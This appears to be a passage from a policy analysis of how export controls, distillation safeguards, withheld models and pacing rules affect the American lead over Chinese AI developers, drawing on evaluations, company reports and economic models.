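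Samsung also benefited from high spillovers at first. The industry's leaders took almost 15 years to get from 64K to 256M memory chips, and Samsung took less than 11. To pass its rivals, by the end it must have been doing its own research at least as fast as they were. The Japanese companies had reached that stage earlier, with their laboratories of the late 1970s.

Samsung and the Soviet Union both had Western equipment, so access to machines does not fully explain why Samsung succeeded and the Soviet Union failed. Soviet factories had quotas, while Samsung had customers who would buy elsewhere if its chips were late or faulty. That pressure forced Samsung to learn how to make good chips cheaply.

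China has such customers, and its engineers did original work to make N+3 with DUV machines. It also benefits from spillovers. Lin Nan, one of the leading researchers on its EUV light sources, worked at ASML from 2015 to 2021. In these respects China looks more like Samsung than like the Soviet Union, and without export controls it might well be closing the gap. The controls hold back both sources of progress, because without EUV machines SMIC can't copy a process that needs them or gain experience running its own.

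## Which restrictions and conditions preserve a lead

The ban on selling EUV machines to China began in 2019 and probably still holds back Chinese chipmakers. Other restrictions delay followers once, and the followers then make up the lost time. In Gan's model, whether a restriction has a lasting effect depends on which part of the follower's progress it affects.

| Restriction | What it changes | What happens to the bought delay |
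|---|---|---|
| Withholding one model | The date when followers can start learning from its outputs | Fades after release |
| Holding back every model for the same number of months | The age of the models followers learn from | Grows to at most that number of months, then stays |
| Limiting access and keeping methods secret | The spillover rate, δ | Grows slowly and lasts while the limits work |
| Chip controls | Mainly followers' own research, but also δ | Lasts until followers find other chips |
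| Pacing rules | The leader's speed | Lasts while followers depend on the leader |

The extra lead from a one-off delay halves every six and a half months at Gan's spillover rate. A standing restriction keeps the lead larger for as long as it works, but if a government lifts its chip controls or a leader starts publishing its methods again, the lead gradually shrinks towards its old size.

### Withholding a model: Mythos Preview

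Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview is the easiest case to follow, because AISI ran the same tests on Mythos and several later models. In one test, a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, the AI starts without any passwords and has to find vulnerabilities, steal credentials and reach a protected database, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

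OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 2 of 10 attempts, Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported. AISI published that result on 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos. With ten attempts each, one extra success is weak evidence that either model is better. GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of AISI's expert-level short tasks and Mythos solved 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, so the two models were about equally good.

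But Anthropic kept improving Mythos. In AISI's tests, a newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated attack, on an industrial control system.

Open-weight models took longer. Kimi K3 completed AISI's test, The Last Ones, once in ten attempts in July, but its average result was far behind those of the best American models. GLM-5.3 came closer to Mythos in August by building complete exploits on its own, though this was a different test. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August, almost five months after Anthropic announced Mythos.

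These dates show how far each follower lagged behind Mythos, but not how much of the lag Anthropic caused by withholding it. Withholding Mythos probably caused none of OpenAI's lag. OpenAI must have been close to finishing GPT-5.5 when Anthropic announced Mythos, so it would hardly have had time to learn from Mythos's outputs even if Anthropic had released it. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4, had solved 52.4% of the expert-level tasks, so the two companies made a similar jump within weeks of each other.

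How much the restriction delayed Z.ai is harder to judge. If Anthropic had sold access to Mythos from 7 April and copying it took three months, as in Anson Ho's hypothetical, Z.ai could have had a copy in early July, about five weeks before it announced GLM-5.3. The true delay is probably shorter, because safeguards spoiled Z.ai's attempt to extract cyber skills from Fable and might have done the same with Mythos. Z.ai could also learn from GPT-5.5, which was on sale, and from its own hacking challenges.

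| What Anthropic could have done instead | Who would have had the capability sooner | Delay bought by withholding Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Everyone | Almost 5 months |
| Sell access with safeguards | Paying customers, as far as the safeguards allowed | About 3 weeks |
| Sell access with safeguards | Users of open-weight models, through distillation | Perhaps 0 to 5 weeks |

Some defenders used the time well. According to Anthropic's May 2026 policy paper *2028*, Firefox's developers had access to Mythos and fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025.

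### Access limits and secrecy

By November 2026 there were signs that safeguards against distillation were slowing Chinese developers. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month, but missed the date. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that increasingly effective safeguards at American companies were part of the reason (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026). Z.ai then hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, so the safeguards had delayed it by perhaps a few weeks by that point.

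DeepSeek's researchers expected a larger effect. In October, they estimated internally that losing all access to distillation could increase their lag behind the best American models from 3–6 months to nine months, according to The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026). The nine-month figure also appeared in headlines that mentioned export controls, such as Ahmed's (2026) in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But DeepSeek's estimate concerned distillation, and it describes what might happen after a complete cutoff, not a measured lag.

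In Gan's model, the long-run lag is inversely proportional to the spillover rate. If cutting off distillation raised the lag to nine months, distillation must supply a third of all spillovers if the lag was six months before, or two thirds if it was three. This is a rough calculation from a second-hand report, and outsiders cannot check how DeepSeek's researchers reached their figure. Still, it suggests that the share of one half assumed earlier for illustration was a reasonable guess.

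Cutting off distillation completely would require every leader to cooperate. After OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to copy, Moonshot started distilling models from Google and Meta, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Google's and Meta's latest models were attractive substitutes, but one person familiar with Moonshot said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safeguards had slowed its work.

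Secrecy about methods has a similar weakness. According to the AI Futures Project, American and Chinese companies constantly take one another's algorithmic advances by studying models, reading papers and hiring researchers. The group thinks this is why the leading companies in both countries are within about a year of each other.

Strict secrecy can also slow the leader. AI Futures Project gives the example of moving researchers to a military base and banning their phones, which would make many of them quit. The leader would lower the spillover rate but also slow its own progress, and could end up with a smaller lead than with looser security.

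### Chip controls and the compute gap

The gap between the United States and China is much wider in compute than in the quality of their best models. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. According to a study cited in Anthropic's paper, the American advantage would be about eleven to one if the government tightens its controls. The gap in production is wider still. According to another analysis cited in the paper, Huawei's output of computing power will fall from 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 2% in 2027.

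Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI.

China's share of compute is larger than its own production would allow because its companies also use American chips. They bought some before the controls and smuggled in others afterwards. In one case that Anthropic cites, federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. Chinese companies also use American chips in foreign data centres, which they could rent because American law until recently covered the sale of chips but not their use over the internet.

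A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this loophole. Anyone who supplies American AI chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). The website also cites a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive in developing Kimi K3.

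The effect depends on where a company gets its compute. Moonshot rents chips abroad for training, and it has cancelled a $150 million deal for Nvidia chips in Indonesia. Z.ai has switched on part of a data centre that runs on Chinese chips. Even so, one Reuters source said the rule could delay GLM-5.5 until the first quarter of 2027 or later.

Moonshot expects the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its foreign compute. Its lag behind the frontier grows between releases, so the average lag is half an interval longer than the lag on release day. A 12-month interval would therefore add three months to the average lag if each new model were as close to the frontier on release as before. The increase could be larger, because a company with less compute would probably also release weaker models.

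Other companies have reported delays. Tencent said in November that its next model would be late, and EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) quotes an analyst who blames the chip controls.

#### How much delay the controls have bought

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, but the controls may not have caused all of that lag. AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, before the rule on foreign data centres. A company that pays 60% more on a flat budget has to wait for the cost of reaching a given capability to fall enough to offset the difference. That takes about two months if the cost falls 15-fold a year, and about five if it falls threefold.

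These figures cover only the higher price. They leave out any effect on spillovers and the chips that Chinese companies could not get at any price. They are also based on the assumption that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without the controls, although easier access to chips might have attracted more investment.

*China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), a RAND commentary, offers a different reason to value a compute lead. It argued that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep a lasting advantage in total compute. The forecast about models was wrong by Epoch AI's measure, since every model at the frontier of its index has been American, though the point about compute still holds. Running AI for millions of users takes many chips, so export controls can limit how widely China uses a capability even after its developers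 have reached it. They do much less against a danger that needs only one copy of a model, such as an attack on a poorly defended network.

#### Anthropic's scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States has closed the loopholes in its chip controls and disrupted distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. If an American company then makes a jump as large as Mythos, China does not have a similar model until 2029 or 2030. In the second, the loopholes stay open, Chinese companies are only a few months behind, and they are winning customers abroad with cheaper models.

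These are hypothetical scenarios in support of a policy, and Anthropic competes with the companies it wants the government to restrict. In the earlier example, halving the spillover rate gives a long-run lag of 12 months. To reach the longer lead of 24 months, the United States would have to cut the spillover rate by about 70% and also halve China's own research. DeepSeek's estimate of nine months without any distillation is below even the 12-month figure, although it does not include the effect of tighter chip controls.

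#### Whether scarcity makes followers stronger

Critics of chip controls argue that the controls force Chinese developers to become more efficient. In *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the industry analyst Brendan Burke says that Chinese labs made attention about ten times less complex to compute because they were short of chips, while American labs initially just used more compute. Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI, says that Chinese models do reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American models.

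Z.ai's GLM-5.4 may be another example. It came out on 23 November, while the larger GLM-5.5 was delayed, and has about 750 billion parameters. Z.ai, which sells the model, says a new design lets it perform as well as models three or four times its size.

Anthropic replies that developers need compute to find better algorithms, because they have to test many ideas. It accepts that Chinese labs innovate but says this has not made up for their shortage of chips. The two positions are compatible, because a shortage can push a company to look for efficiency gains that one with more chips would ignore, while also limiting how many experiments it can run.

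Like other published methods, efficiency gains also reach the leaders. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American developers already build products on Chinese open models.

Controls might also speed up China's own chip industry by giving it customers. Moonshot, for example, plans to approach Chinese chipmakers now that renting abroad has become harder. Anthropic sees little evidence that the controls will produce a serious rival, and points out that China was investing heavily in chips before they began. AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s if the controls were weakly enforced, and in the late 2030s if the United States enforced them well and extended them to key chipmaking equipment and components.

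Chip controls can also shift followers' efforts towards distillation. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that Chinese organisations were using American models' outputs in increasingly sophisticated ways to offset the chip shortage (*China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip*, 2026). Restricting either chips or distillation is less effective if the other stays open. The United States and its companies were tightening both restrictions when the delays occurred in late 2026, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

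### Forces that could widen a lead

#### AI-assisted research and unreleased models

Leaders increasingly use AI to develop AI, which could make compute matter more. AI Futures Project modelled a company whose AI systems multiplied its research talent a thousandfold, with each system as productive as the best human researchers. In the model, progress sped up only 25-fold, because the company did not have enough compute to test all the new ideas. If the model is right, followers will find it harder to use good researchers to make up for a lack of chips, since AI will give the leader as many researchers as it can use.

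Followers can also use AI in their research, including the leader's models if they can get access. Anthropic says Chinese labs already use American models this way. A leader can prevent this by keeping its best model to itself. Its researchers then have better tools than followers until the model is released, and if their work leads to an even better model, the advantage can compound. Withholding a model could therefore widen a lead even if it had no effect on distillation, but the lead would be hard for outsiders to see.

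Either side could gain by concentrating its compute. In AI Futures Project's forecast, China puts 10% of the world's advanced compute into a single national project, while the largest American company has 15 to 20%. The leading American project would then have at most twice as much compute as the Chinese one, despite a five-to-one American advantage at the national level. Merging American projects would widen the American lead in compute between the top projects.

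#### Converging and diverging leads

RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work) would fade and when it would become permanent dominance of the economy. RAND simulated two competitors under a wide range of assumptions and found two kinds of outcome. In the convergent regime, the follower catches up because technology spreads and investment takes time to adjust. In the divergent regime, the leader's advantages compound so strongly that even a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

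A leader could pull further ahead if its AI improves itself, but RAND found that ordinary economic feedback could also be enough. A leader with more customers collects more data from them and uses it to build better models, which attract more customers. It can also spend its profits on data centres that a follower cannot afford.

A small change to Gan's equation shows why there would be a threshold. Suppose each point of lead adds φ points a month to the leader's speed, through better research tools or higher profits. The gap then changes each month by

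ν − a + (φ − δ)G

In the example, ν − a is 1.6 points and δ is about 13%. If φ is 5%, the gap settles at about 19 points instead of 12. If φ is higher than δ, the gap never settles, because the leader gains more from being ahead than the follower gains from copying. This equation is much simpler than RAND's simulation, but it shows how a modest restriction on spillovers could have a large effect when φ and δ are close and very little effect when they are far apart.

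RAND also found that a follower gets much better returns from acting while the economic gap is small than from trying to stop the leader later. A government that expects the divergent regime therefore has a reason to react strongly to early restrictions, such as by funding its own chips at a loss. The simulations show what could happen under various assumptions but do not establish which regime the real AI industry is in.

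A growing lead does not necessarily give defenders more time either. In the modified equation, a wider gap increases spillovers, so the follower reaches the leader's present level slightly sooner. The lead would give defenders more time only if it also weakened the follower's own research, for example by taking away its customers and investors.

#### When a constant lag means a growing gap

If progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in capability grows. According to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the length of software tasks that the best AI models can complete is doubling about every four months. At that rate, if the leader can complete 20-hour tasks today, a follower six months behind can complete 7-hour tasks. A year from now, the leader will be able to complete 160-hour tasks and the follower 57-hour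 tasks. The follower will still be six months behind, but the difference will have grown from 13 hours to over 100.

The leader's model can complete tasks 2.8 times as long in both cases, so the gap has not changed when measured as a ratio. But the ratio also depends on the speed of progress. If the doubling time were eight months, a six-month lag would give a ratio of only 1.7.

As AI progress speeds up, the United States could therefore gain a larger military or economic advantage from the same six-month lead. Defenders would still have only six months to prepare before followers reached the leader's current capabilities, and they would have to prepare for a bigger jump each time.

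### Slowing the leader

Pacing rules, which slow the leader's research, are the only restriction here that delays a new capability for everyone. The usual objection is that followers would use the time to catch up. In June 2026, the US government held up Anthropic's release of Mythos 5 for two weeks before allowing a limited release. *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) repeats a warning from CNBC that such measures could help Chinese companies. But waiting two weeks for permission to release a model does not slow research much. The leader may lose customers during the wait, but followers also go two more weeks without the model's outputs.

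A real slowdown by the leader might also slow followers that depend on it. *America First*, an essay written in response to the Pacing the Frontier open letter, points out a tension between two claims that American companies and officials make. They warn that China would overtake the United States if the United States slowed down, but they also say that Chinese companies make progress by copying American models. If the second claim is largely true, the United States could slow the whole field by slowing its own companies, without waiting for a treaty.

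Gan's model supports this argument when spillovers are large. If the leader in the example halves its speed from 2 points a month to 1, it takes 12 months instead of 6 to gain its next 12 points. The follower slows too, reaching that level after about 17 months instead of 12, so the leader's lead at that level shrinks only from six months to a little over five.

The result is different for a follower that also starts six months behind but does most of its own research. If its own research supplied 1.6 of its 2 points a month, instead of 0.4, it would overtake the slower leader after about 15 months.

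tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down, not how large it is now. They divide the sources of Chinese capability into homegrown ones, which are domestic compute, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The latter include distillation, smuggled chips, training environments bought from American suppliers, espionage, and help from American models in research. They pay most attention to distillation, because it may have a large effect and seems relatively easy to restrict.

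China would still get some help from the United States even if American research slowed. Smuggled chips would keep arriving and adding to China's own research, and Chinese companies could keep using American models they already had access to. Distillation and stolen algorithms would help less over time, because followers would gradually run out of new things to learn from them. A slowdown would work better if the government also enforced its chip controls.

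The share of Chinese progress that comes from American models is also unknown. *America First* mentions one researcher's rough estimate, but it calls its own argument speculation and acknowledges that Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use. It suggests measuring how much of each foreign model's capability depends on public American models. DeepSeek's estimate is a partial answer for one company, since it covers only distillation and not how fast DeepSeek would improve if the best American models stopped improving.

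The effect of a restriction also depends on which companies it covers. If Anthropic slowed down alone, Chinese companies could copy OpenAI and Google, just as Moonshot switched the models it distilled from when two companies tightened their safeguards. If American companies slowed their releases but not their research, followers that rely on distillation would slow down, as *America First* notes, and the American lead would grow, but so would the gap between what the companies have and what the public knows about. The companies might then reach dangerous capabilities as early as before, with less warning for everyone else.
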